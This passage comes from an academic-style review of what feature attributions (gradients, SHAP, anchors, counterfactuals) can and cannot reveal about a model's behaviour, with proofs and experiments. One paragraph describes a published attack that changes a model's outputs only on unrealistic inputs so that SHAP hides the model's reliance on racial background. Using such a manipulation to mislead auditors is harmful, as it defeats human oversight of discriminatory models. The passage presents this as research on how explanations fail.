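For polynomials, a bound on the degree serves the same purpose. Suppose the recipient knows that the model is a parabola in one feature, income. The outputs at $x_0$ and at two other incomes determine the parabola, including its slope at $x_0$. Once she knows the slope, most combinations of outputs at those two incomes are impossible. Günther and colleagues also bound the coefficients, because their proof treats these polynomials as a special case of functions with bounded gradients and curvature. Under their newer definition, the bound on the degree is enough.

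Gradients are also provably informative for functions that are linear on each cell of a grid, as long as the recipient knows the grid. She then knows that the gradient stays the same up to the edge of the cell. Many neural networks are piecewise linear too, because they consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. But the recipient doesn't normally know where each linear piece ends.

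Günther and colleagues connect their theorem to experiments on image classifiers, in which people often find gradients noisy in ordinary networks but readable in networks trained to resist small perturbations. They also cite work that reports good explanations from networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1. The theorem only partly explains this last result, because it also implies that limiting steepness isn't enough by itself. If those networks' gradients reliably predict nearby outputs, the networks presumably have low curvature as well.

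### SHAP on deep trees and additive models

A tree has zero gradient almost everywhere, but its SHAP values are usually not zero, because SHAP compares outputs at inputs that are far apart. However, the interventional SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$.

With two features, income and age, the second group consists of people with exactly the applicant's income or exactly her age. On a plot of income against age, they form a cross through $x_0$. The cross has no area, so a random sample almost surely misses it. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore agree with $f$ on the cross and have any outputs on the sample.

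Keeping the average output unchanged takes another step. Suppose the true model outputs 0 for 100 sampled applicants, and the proof needs a tree that outputs 1 for all of them. Setting the output to 1 in a small box around each applicant, with each box containing 0.001% of the population, raises the average by 0.001. Lowering the output by 0.01 in a region that contains 10% of the population and avoids both the boxes and the cross restores both the average and the SHAP values at $x_0$. Günther and colleagues use this construction to prove that SHAP is fully uninformative on trees of unlimited depth.

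The proof puts no limit on the outputs so that the compensation is possible. If a recipient knew that scores never exceed 1, and the SHAP values implied an average of exactly 1, she could conclude that nearly everyone scores 1.

An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, such as an income part plus an age part. SHAP separates these parts correctly. The SHAP value for income is the income part evaluated at the applicant's income, minus the average of that part. More surprisingly, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is fully uninformative even for additive models if each part is a tree of unlimited depth.

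This is because knowing the correct value of the income part at £30,000 doesn't restrict its value at £30,050. We can produce any pattern of outputs on the sample by changing only the income part of $f$. Everyone in the sample has a different income, so we can give the income part whatever value we need in a tiny interval around each one. We then restore the average by slightly shifting the income part at all incomes outside these intervals, except the applicant's.

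In the follow-up paper *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe additive models as the case in which SHAP does exactly what one would like. If you plot the SHAP values of many patients against their ages, the dots follow the age part of the model, and you can read off how a patient's predicted risk would change at another age. This fits the theorem, because the plot is exact only at the ages it contains. Drawing a line between the dots assumes that the age part doesn't jump in between, which is true of most sensible models but doesn't follow from the SHAP values.

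Limiting a tree's depth makes SHAP informative because it restricts which functions the tree can represent. The simplest example is a tree with one split on income, where incomes are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000. An applicant with £40,000 gets the output 0, and her SHAP value is $-0.3$, so the average output is 0.3. Suppose someone with £41,000 gets a different output, $v$. The split must lie between the two incomes, so everyone above £41,000 also gets $v$, and everyone below £40,000 gets 0. The average is then between $0.59v$ and $0.60v$, which puts $v$ between 0.50 and 0.51, whereas without the SHAP value it could have been any nonzero number.

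The proof for a tree of depth $K$ extends this idea. Such a tree has at most $2^K$ endpoints, and a sample can contain so many different outputs close to $x_0$ that the tree needs all of them to reproduce those outputs. The tree then has no splits left for the remaining inputs, so more than half of the population must share the output of some nearby sampled points. The average output limits what that shared output can be. At depth 20 a tree can have over a million endpoints, so this argument needs samples of about that size.

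### When the data lie on a diagonal

Günther and colleagues also study functions that are constant within each cell of a grid, where the recipient knows the grid and therefore where the output can change. If every cell contains data, SHAP is informative. In a three-by-three grid, for example, a sample with one applicant in each of the eight cells other than that of $x_0$ determines the whole function, including its average. The SHAP values at $x_0$ also determine the average, so they rule out every pattern of outputs with a different average.

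SHAP can fail on the same simple functions if the features are strongly related. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into low, middle and high bands for both income and rent. Each applicant is in the same band for both, and each band contains a third of the applicants. One model outputs a risk score of 1 for low income, 0 for middle and $-1$ for high, and ignores rent. A second model uses rent in the same way and ignores income. Because the bands always match, the two models give every applicant the same score.

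For an applicant in the low band, SHAP gives the first model a score of 1 for income and 0 for rent, and gives the second model 0 for income and 1 for rent. The difference comes entirely from invented applicants, such as those with low income and high rent. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative in this setting if the recipient already knows that the average output is zero. Otherwise, the SHAP values would reveal the average. Their proof takes any outputs on the diagonal and chooses outputs for the empty cells that give the required SHAP values at $x_0$.

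These SHAP values are right in one sense, since they identify the feature each model uses. That would matter to an applicant who expected her income to rise while her rent stayed the same. But the data contain no applicants with that combination of income and rent, and under the definition, only outputs on inputs drawn from the data distribution count.

Explanations that depend on impossible inputs can also be used to deceive people. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack on models whose outputs for real people depend only on sensitive features such as racial background. The attack changes a model's outputs only on unrealistic inputs, which reduces the SHAP values of the sensitive features to zero. People's judgments of explanations may not protect them from such deception. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings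 to a variant of Shapley values that draws every missing feature independently, although this variant produces even more impossible inputs than the usual one.

### Imperfect and perfect anchors

An anchor can be uninformative about trees of unlimited depth, even though it covers a whole region of inputs. For example, the rule "income above £40,000, so grant" has a precision of 0.95 if the model grants loans to 95% of the applicants who satisfy it. If 20 people in the sample satisfy the rule, such a tree may still refuse all 20. It can put each of them in a box that contains 0.01% of the applicants covered by the rule, for a total of 0.2%. It can then refuse everyone in the boxes and another 4.8% elsewhere in the region, but grant the loan to the applicant at $x_0$. The precision is then 0.95, as required.

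Günther and colleagues use this construction to prove that anchors with any precision strictly between 0 and 1 are fully uninformative on such trees. The result depends on their strict definition, under which an explanation is informative only if it makes a pattern impossible, not just extremely unlikely. If 20 applicants are drawn at random from those who satisfy the rule, the chance that the model refuses all of them is $0.05^{20}$, or about one in $10^{26}$. The proof avoids this small probability by choosing the refused applicants after seeing the sample. A real bank fixes its model first, so someone who knows the anchor's precision has very good reason to expect that the next random applicant who satisfies the rule will get the loan.

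Günther and colleagues leave a high-probability version of their theory for future research. Such a version would probably make imperfect anchors informative, but gradients would remain uninformative. One can choose $\delta$ before drawing the sample and make it so small that the chance of sampling an input in the altered region is below one in a billion. The original and altered functions then agree on practically every sample, although they have different gradients at $x_0$.

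SHAP would become slightly more informative because its scores reveal the average output, which makes some samples very unlikely. But the average is the same for every applicant, and a vendor could publish it without SHAP. How SHAP divides credit between the features would still add no information on deep trees, because the division depends on outputs on the cross, and a deep tree can change those without changing any outputs outside an extremely thin strip.

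The original definition is sufficient for perfect anchors. If a rule has precision 1, the model grants the loan to practically everyone who satisfies it. Not a single refusal among them is possible, because even the smallest box of refusals would lower the precision, so the box construction no longer works. Perfect anchors are therefore informative on trees of any depth.

Perfect anchors are hard to obtain in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues designed their algorithm to give guarantees that hold only with high probability. Seldon's software for computing anchors lets the user set the precision that a rule must reach. Sampling can't prove that an anchor is perfect either. Even 10,000 random checks without an exception show, with 95% confidence, only that the precision is at least about 0.9997.

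An algorithm with access to the model's internals could prove that a rule has no exceptions, but this can take a very long time. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that computing explanations of this kind is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard for random forests (which combine many decision trees) and for neural networks. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly.

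### Weak and strong counterfactuals

A weak counterfactual is in effect one more prediction. For example, an applicant refused with an income of £30,000 might learn that the model would have approved an income of £45,000. Deep trees, continuous functions and differentiable functions can all fit any finite list of inputs and outputs, so they can match the counterfactual and still produce any pattern on the sample. Günther and colleagues therefore conclude that weak counterfactuals are fully uninformative on all three classes.

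Real models can also change their decisions abruptly near a counterfactual. Günther and colleagues plot the decision boundary of a random forest and a counterfactual that suggests working more hours. Someone who worked even more hours would lose the favourable decision. They concede that a bank might be unlikely to use a model with such an odd boundary, but point out that the applicant can't take this for granted.

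If the model is a tree with one split on income, the counterfactual of £45,000 is very informative. The split must lie between £30,000 and £45,000, so the model refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000 and grants loans to everyone who earns more than £45,000. A deeper tree can alternate between the two decisions, but its number of endpoints limits how often. The counterfactual uses one of these endpoints, which rules out some patterns of alternating decisions on the other side of $x_0$.

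A Lipschitz bound also helps if the recipient learns the counterfactual's score as well as its label. Suppose the bank grants loans to applicants with positive scores, the counterfactual scores 0.2, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every input less than 0.1 from the counterfactual then has a positive score. If the recipient knew only the label, the score could be as low as a millionth, which would guarantee positive scores only within half a millionth of the counterfactual.

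Unlike gradients, counterfactuals are informative when the recipient knows only a bound on the function's steepness. Such a bound restricts the outputs near any input whose output she knows. The prediction already gives her the output at $x_0$, and the gradient there doesn't narrow the possibilities on the sample any further. A counterfactual gives her the output at another input, so the bound also restricts the outputs near that input.

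A strong counterfactual needs no such bound, because every input closer to $x_0$ than the counterfactual has the same label as $x_0$. For the product $x_1x_2$ with a threshold of 0.5, this region contains everything in the unit square within 0.41 of $(1,1)$, or 13% of the square. If an alteration changed the label of even one sampled input in the region to "no", that input would be a closer counterfactual and the explanation would be false.

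The region that a guarantee covers must have positive probability. Software often looks for the smallest change to a single feature, such as income alone, that flips the label. This guarantees that no smaller change to any one feature would flip it, but doesn't cover changes to two features at once. The guarantee covers only line segments through $x_0$, which a random sample almost surely misses, and Günther and colleagues show that such counterfactuals are uninformative on rich classes. They also find that, for the same reason, it isn't enough to know that the loan would still be granted if the applicant saved even more than the counterfactual suggests. It would be enough to know that all inputs in a box around the counterfactual have the same label.

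Practical searches usually aren't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys how hard it is to find. An efficient algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual for a single decision tree. For ReLU networks, even deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

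An approximate guarantee would still make a counterfactual informative. If an algorithm never returned a counterfactual more than twice as far from $x_0$ as the nearest one, every input within half the returned distance would have the same label as $x_0$. But Artelt and colleagues cite a proof that, for ReLU networks with $n$ neurons, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor much smaller than $\ln n$ (about 7 for 1,000 neurons) unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

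Their own results concern yes-or-no features and a common objective that combines the size of the change with the error in the desired output. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come within even an exponentially large factor of the objective's best value.

These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easier. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, used mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to find counterfactuals for neural networks with guarantees on their distance from the input. On three datasets about income, criminal reoffending and credit, this took about as long as gradient-based searches. A provider who can give such a guarantee offers a much more valuable explanation than one who returns the same counterfactual without it.

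### Any finite number of explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that collecting more explanations doesn't help on the rich classes. If one explanation from a method is fully uninformative, so is any finite number of them at randomly chosen inputs, with an exception for overlapping anchors. The result applies to averaging SHAP values over a dataset, which practitioners often do to find out which features matter overall.

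For gradients, the proof repeats the local alteration at each explained input. A million gradients require a million alterations, each confined to a region small enough to avoid the other regions and the sample. The proof also covers SmoothGrad as people use it in practice, since an average of 50 gradients can't contain more information than the 50 gradients themselves. For SHAP, each explained point adds one cross, but even a million crosses have no area. Weak counterfactuals only add to the inputs and outputs that the function has to fit.

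By the same standard, a million predictions are uninformative about the model's other outputs, because a function from a rich class can match all of them and do anything at the next input. The theorem therefore shows that, without some limit on the model's complexity, neither explanations nor tests on more inputs can establish with certainty what the model will do elsewhere. It doesn't show that explanations are worse than testing. Tests on random inputs can still provide statistical evidence, such as an estimate of how often the model grants loans, while a million gradients aren't enough to determine even that rate.

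Overlapping anchors are an exception because two imperfect rules can combine into a perfect one. Suppose 10% of applicants earn more than £50,000, and the rule "income above £50,000, so grant" has a precision of 0.90. Its exceptions then make up 1% of all applicants. Suppose also that 20% earn more than £40,000, and the rule "income above £40,000, so grant" has a precision of 0.95. Its exceptions also make up 1% of all applicants. The second rule covers everyone the first does, so the exceptions must be the same people, and practically everyone who earns between £40,000 and £50,000 gets the loan. However, this deduction requires exact precisions. If the second precision were 0.949, the model could refuse applicants in that band amounting to 0.02% of all applicants, and those refused could include every sampled applicant in the band.

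## Why attribution scores can fail to reveal what a model does nearby

An explanation can rule out some pattern of outputs without answering a person's question. A loan applicant usually wants to know something specific, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. If SHAP or Integrated Gradients gives her income a positive attribution, she will probably take that to mean yes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this reading can be wrong, and that no way of interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

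### Two models with the same score

A model with one feature, $t$, is enough to show why. Suppose $t$ lies between −1 and 1, the baseline is the uniform distribution on that range, and the explained point is $t = 0.1$. The user wants to know how the output changes within 0.2 of that point, between −0.1 and 0.3.

With only one feature, a complete attribution must give it the whole difference between the output and the average output:

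$$\phi = f(0.1) - \mathbb{E}[f(T)], \qquad T \sim \text{Uniform}[-1, 1].$$

Model A is $f(t) = t$, so raising the feature raises the output. Its output at 0.1 is 0.1 and its average output is 0, so the score is 0.1.

Model B outputs $-t$ between −0.1 and 0.3, so raising the feature lowers the output there. Outside that interval, the output can follow any curve that keeps the model continuous and averages −0.225. For example, it can rise in a straight line from about −0.43 at $t = -1$ to 0.1 at $t = -0.1$, and stay at −0.3 for every $t$ above 0.3. The interval contains 20% of the baseline, and the outputs in it average −0.1, so the overall average is $0.2 \times (-0.1) + 0.8 \times (-0.225) = -0.2$. The output at 0.1 is −0.1, so the score is $-0.1 - (-0.2) = 0.1$, the same as for Model A.

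The two models have different outputs at the explained point, so someone who knew the output could tell them apart. Adding 0.2 to Model B everywhere removes this difference. Model B's output and average both rise by 0.2, so its score stays at 0.1, and its output at the explained point becomes 0.1, the same as Model A's.

The score can't show whether the feature matters locally, either. A third model could output 0.1 everywhere between −0.1 and 0.3 and average −0.025 elsewhere. Its score would also be 0.1, even though small changes to the feature wouldn't affect its output. Model A gets a score of 0 at $t = 0$, although its output depends on the feature as strongly there as anywhere else.

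These models are all simple. Model B consists of three straight pieces, so a network with three ReLU units can compute it, and its output never changes faster than Model A's. The gradient failed on rich classes because a function could have a steep bump in a tiny region. Model B has no such bump, so a Lipschitz bound of 1 wouldn't exclude it. A modest curvature bound doesn't prevent misleading scores either. The parabola $-t^2$ has a second derivative of only −2 and is falling at $t = 0.1$, but its score there is positive, at about 0.32.

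The score is even informative here in the sense of Günther and colleagues, if the recipient knows that the model has one feature and a Lipschitz bound of 1. From the output and the score, she can work out that the average output is 0. This rules out, for example, a model whose output rises at the maximum rate in both directions away from $t = 0.1$, a pattern that a large enough sample would show. But she still can't tell whether the output rises or falls at the point she cares about.

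### The theorem and its two assumptions

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing between two hypotheses. $H_0$ might be "the output falls as this feature rises near $x_0$", and $H_1$ might be "the output rises". The user sees the attribution $\phi(f, x_0)$ and decides for $H_1$ with probability $h(\phi(f, x_0))$, which is 0 or 1 unless she tosses a coin. The quality of her decision rule $h$ has two components:

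$$\text{Specificity}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f, x_0))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sensitivity}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f, x_0)).$$

In medicine, specificity is the share of healthy people a test clears, and sensitivity is the share of sick people it catches. There is no agreed population of models for computing such shares, so the definitions use the worst model in each group. A user who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" with probability $p$ has specificity $1 - p$ and sensitivity $p$, which sum to 1. By the theorem, no decision rule has a higher sum when the attribution method is complete and linear.

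Models A and B are enough to prove the case of one feature. Because they have the same score, the user must answer "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. Her sensitivity is at most $p$, because Model A rises, and her specificity is at most $1 - p$, because Model B falls.

The general argument needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, because Model B makes up the difference in its average there. Second, the function class must contain models with each of the two local behaviours and enough freedom elsewhere to make their scores match. Neural networks have that freedom, but linear functions don't, because their slope near $x_0$ is also their slope everywhere else.

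Linearity is what extends the argument to many features. Suppose the model is additive, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. A linear attribution scores each feature by its own function alone, and completeness then fixes the score of feature $j$ at

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_{0,j}) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

Changing income's part of the model from Model A's to Model B's leaves every score the same, including income's, so the user can't tell the two models apart even from the full list of scores. Switching from SHAP to Integrated Gradients with the same baseline doesn't help either, because all complete and linear methods give identical scores on additive models like these. The theorem applies even if the user's own model isn't additive, as long as she can't rule out that it is.

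The interventional version of SHAP is linear in this sense. The version that conditions on the known features isn't, because it also credits a feature for the information that feature carries about correlated features. This exception rarely helps in practice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* reports that the most commonly used open-source packages compute the interventional version.

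Language models add a complication because their outputs can vary from one run to the next. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that some ways of computing Shapley values then no longer guarantee the usual properties. Losing these guarantees hardly gets a user around the theorem, since she can't learn anything about the model's behaviour nearby from random variation in the scores.

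The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because both methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later work misstates the theorem. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

### What the score compares

A score of 0.1 for Model B is correct, because the output at $t = 0.1$ is 0.1 higher than the average output on the baseline. The mistake is to treat this comparison with the baseline as a forecast of what a small change would do.

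*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the model is $x_1 - x_2^2$ and the person being scored has $x_2 = 4$. If $x_2$ is uniform between 2 and 5 in the data, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13, and the Shapley value of the second feature is $13 - 16 = -3$. If $x_2$ is uniform between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is $+12$. The derivative is $-8$ in both cases, so raising $x_2$ would lower her score in either population, though she could mistake $+12$ for encouragement to raise it. The Shapley value changes sign only because other people's values are more spread out in the second population.

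Errors like this occur even among simple functions, such as the four polynomials $\pm t^2 \pm t$. At $t = 0.1$, with the uniform baseline from before, $t^2 + t$ has slope 1.2 but a score of about $-0.22$. Its negative, $-t^2 - t$, is falling but has a score of about $+0.22$. The scores of the other two polynomials have the correct sign, so a user who trusted the sign would be right half the time.

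A baseline close to $x_0$ would avoid the problem. With the single point $t = 0$ as the baseline, Model A scores $0.1 - 0 = 0.1$ and Model B scores $-0.1 - 0 = -0.1$, so the signs are right. But the user could get this information without an attribution method by comparing the model's outputs at 0 and 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly for questions like this.

Comparing each input with one other input also seems to help when the two are not especially close. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) tested Shapley values on a model of house prices, where more floor space and a better building grade should raise the price and traffic noise should lower it. The researchers measured how often the scores matched these directions, and methods that compared pairs of houses did best for all three features. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test compares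 the scores with what people expect of house prices, not with what the model does. If a badly trained model had learned that noise raises prices, a faithful explanation would have failed the test.

### Why the gradient does better, and only very close by

The gradient distinguishes Models A and B, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. It is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly identifies the model's local behaviour if the changes are small enough. Methods that are both complete and linear lack even this guarantee, because pairs like A and B exist for intervals of any width.

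This is consistent with the result that gradients are fully uninformative on rich classes, because the two results are about different distances. The earlier bank model outputs 0.5 for everyone except in a tiny region around an income of £30,000, where its gradient is 100. An applicant at that income would be right to conclude that earning slightly more will raise her score, but only for about the next £45. After that the score goes back down. How small a change has to be for the gradient to give the right direction depends on the model, and can't be determined from the gradient.

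In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give a more general account of why explanations work at some distances and not others. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear function to the model. The methods differ in where they fit this function and how they measure the error. Plain gradients fit the model immediately around $x_0$, SmoothGrad fits it over noisy copies of $x_0$, and Integrated Gradients fits it along the path from the baseline to $x_0$.

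From this they derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Write $\ell(f, g, x)$ for the error of a simple function $g$ at the input $x$. Then

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

is the worst error that even the best simple function in $\mathcal{G}$ must make somewhere. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof is short. By the definition of $d$, every simple function has an input at which its error is at least that large, and any neighbourhood that contains this input will do.

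For the parabola $-t^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, the best straight-line approximation is the constant −0.5, which is off by at most 0.5. The tangent at $t = 0.1$ is off by at most 0.04 within 0.2 of that point, but it is off by 1.21 at $t = -1$.

The theorem doesn't count against using the tangent near $t = 0.1$, since the neighbourhood where the tangent fails can be anywhere. If the model is linear, $d$ is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more damaging result for a narrower set of methods, whose scores still fail in a neighbourhood the user chooses.

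An experiment by Han and colleagues also gives reason to be careful about rankings of explanation methods, because the winner depends largely on how the tester chooses to disturb the inputs. They trained neural networks on two datasets, one on life expectancy by country and one on home-equity credit, and computed explanations for 100 test inputs. They then disturbed the features that each method had ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the method is good. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when they replaced these features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

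### Scores that put the wrong feature first

Attribution scores can mislead even when people use them only to rank features, as they often do, and not to predict the effect of a change. This can happen even with exact Shapley values and a fully known model. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, study models with yes-or-no features. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also never appears in a minimal set of changes that would flip the prediction.

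One of their models has four features. It outputs 1 if $x_4$ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At $(1,1,1,1)$ the output is 0, because none of the first three features is 0. Changing any one of $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ flips the output to 1, while changing $x_4$ leaves it at 0. $x_4$ is irrelevant in their sense, because fixing the other three features at 1 already guarantees the output. Yet with all 16 inputs equally likely, $x_4$, the only irrelevant feature, has the largest Shapley value, about 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each.

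The reason is again the comparison with the average. If $x_4$ is 0, the output is always 0. Learning that $x_4$ is 1 therefore makes an output of 1 more likely as long as some of the other features are still unknown, and the Shapley value correctly reflects this.

The dispute is about what it means for a feature to have no influence. The Shapley rule guarantees a score of 0 to a feature that never affects the output, but $x_4$ affects it at some inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva want a score of 0 for a feature that doesn't matter to this particular prediction. Their definition seems closer to what someone asking about her own case would expect, although a developer deciding whether the model needs $x_4$ would want the Shapley one.

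They prove that, for any number of features from four up, there are models in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they found similar failures for features with more than two values and for models that choose between more than two classes. A journal article, *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024), followed. The proofs don't show that such failures are common. For four features, they prove that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least 1 of the 65,536 possible models. They call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be much higher.

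A relevant feature can also get a score of 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. If $x_1$ is 0, it outputs −0.5 when $x_2$ is 0 and 1.5 when $x_2$ is 1. At $(1,1)$, changing $x_2$ does nothing and changing $x_1$ raises the output to 1.5. But revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These two changes cancel, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0, while $x_2$ gets 0.25.

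*Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this kind of cancellation as a general weakness of local Shapley values. The weakness matters because practitioners typically average the absolute scores over a dataset and discard features with small averages, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes. In this example they would keep $x_1$, because its average absolute score over the four inputs is 0.25, even though its score is 0 at two of them.

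Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley values but replacing the function $v(S)$, the expected output once the features in $S$ are known, which they blame for the problem. Their main replacement sets $v(S)$ to 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees practically the same output, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ then gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. They prove that under this rule a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) also argue for keeping Shapley values with a new definition.

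Computing the new scores is NP-hard even for some families of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed efficiently. Létoffé and colleagues also tried a change that requires less computation, which runs the standard SHAP software on a yes-or-no version of the model ("is the output similar to the one at $x_0$?"). They tested it on six small decision trees on which the earlier work had found failures. Standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. But these trees are tiny, and the modified version has no general guarantee, since ordinary SHAP scores can fail even on yes-or-no models.

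The repaired scores also can't be used to answer the loan applicant's question, which is whether a higher income would help or hurt her chances. They are never negative, so they can show that income matters to the decision but not in which direction.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorem is about worst cases, and nobody trains Model B on purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, published in 2024, on networks trained on tabular data and images. They tested explanations of these networks on two tasks, recourse and detecting spurious features.

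SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods sometimes did better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

The tabular results are more informative, because the networks were trained in the ordinary way and some simpler methods succeeded where the complete and linear ones failed. The image results are harder to interpret. If every method fails, completeness and linearity can't be the whole explanation, and the task may have been too hard for any local score. The experiments didn't cover language models.

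In a more recent study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did test a language model, GPT-2 Small, though it is old and has only 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are inactive for any given text. They trained small classifiers called probes to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed attributions for the probes' outputs. Then they changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how this affected its likelihood of outputting "wonderful" rather than "awful".

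SHAP and Integrated Gradients only weakly indicated which features had large effects. For a probe with one hidden layer, both methods' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.28 with the size of the effect, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They did not reliably indicate the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.16 for SHAP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients, neither distinguishable from zero. The attribution methods correlated more strongly with one another, between 0.42 and 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

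For a linear probe, the probe's own weights predicted the direction much better than SHAP did, with a correlation of 0.41 versus −0.05. The weights are the probe's gradient, so this result resembles the theorem's contrast between the gradient and complete methods.

Part of the gap, however, may simply come from averaging. For a linear model, a SHAP score is the weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews. If they kept the signs, the differences above and below the average would largely cancel. Scores for individual reviews indicated direction somewhat better, but even among active features the correlations were only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other.

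The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because the attributions explain a probe while the interventions measure what GPT-2 itself does. A probe can rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still do badly on the interventions. The researchers also made small edits to sentences for which they knew the right answer. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the attribution methods identified the changed features fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.52.

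Results on larger models look better, but they answer an easier question. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) tested a variant of SHAP on GPT-4.1-Nano and on versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers inserted nonsense into the models' instructions and measured how much of the credit for the output the method assigned to it. In at least half the cases, the nonsense got none. On code generation with the smallest Qwen model, it got an average of 0.011 of the credit, compared with 0.168 when scores were random.

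If changing a feature never changes a model's output, whatever the values of the other features, every term in that feature's Shapley value is 0, so SHAP should give it a score of 0. But a score of 0 doesn't imply that the feature has no effect on the output. In Létoffé and colleagues' example, the feature $x_1$ also had a score of 0, even though changing it was the only way to change the output.

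## Why explanations change with the input, the training run or the method

An explanation can also be hard to rely on because it changes when nothing important seems to have changed. Two applicants with nearly identical finances may get different main reasons for a refusal. One applicant may get a different reason after the bank retrains its model on the same data, or after it switches from LIME to SHAP. All of this can happen even with very simple models.

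### Similar inputs that need opposite advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution method can both always point towards recourse and vary continuously with the input. One of their examples arose after the Dutch railways rejected van Erven's photo for a transport card and he couldn't work out why. In the example, a website accepts a portrait only if the person stands out from the background. The score is the squared difference between the average brightness of the background and that of the person.

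Let brightness range from 0 to 1, with the person at 0.5, and let $t$ be the background's brightness minus the person's. The score is then $t^2$. Suppose the website requires a score of at least 0.09, so $t$ must be at least 0.3 or at most −0.3, and the user can change the background's brightness by up to 0.4. At $t = 0.2$ the user has to make the background lighter, because making it dark enough would take a change of 0.5. At $t = -0.2$ the user has to make it darker.

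Suppose an attribution scores the background as positive for "lighter" and negative for "darker". The score has to be positive at 0.2 and negative at −0.2, so if it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. Users can fix every photo in between, but they can't tell from a score of zero whether to lighten or darken the background.

In the general theorem, an attribution only has to be a vector that points from $x_0$ towards some input that the user can reach and that gives a good enough output. The vector can have any length, and if no such input exists, it can point anywhere. Even so, for any non-trivial goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no continuous attribution meets this requirement. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which covers only complete and linear methods, this one covers every attribution method. It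 also covers counterfactuals, since the step from $x_0$ to the counterfactual is such a vector.

Each method must therefore fail in one of two ways. SmoothGrad gives the photo a score of $2t$, which is continuous but is zero when the background matches the person. The nearest counterfactual always helps, but it jumps from "darker" to "lighter" at $t = 0$. Fokkema and colleagues also tried the standard methods on photos that the website would reject. For one photo, the gradient methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. None of these maps helped, because changing all pixels equally doesn't change the contrast, although a darker background would have got the photo accepted.

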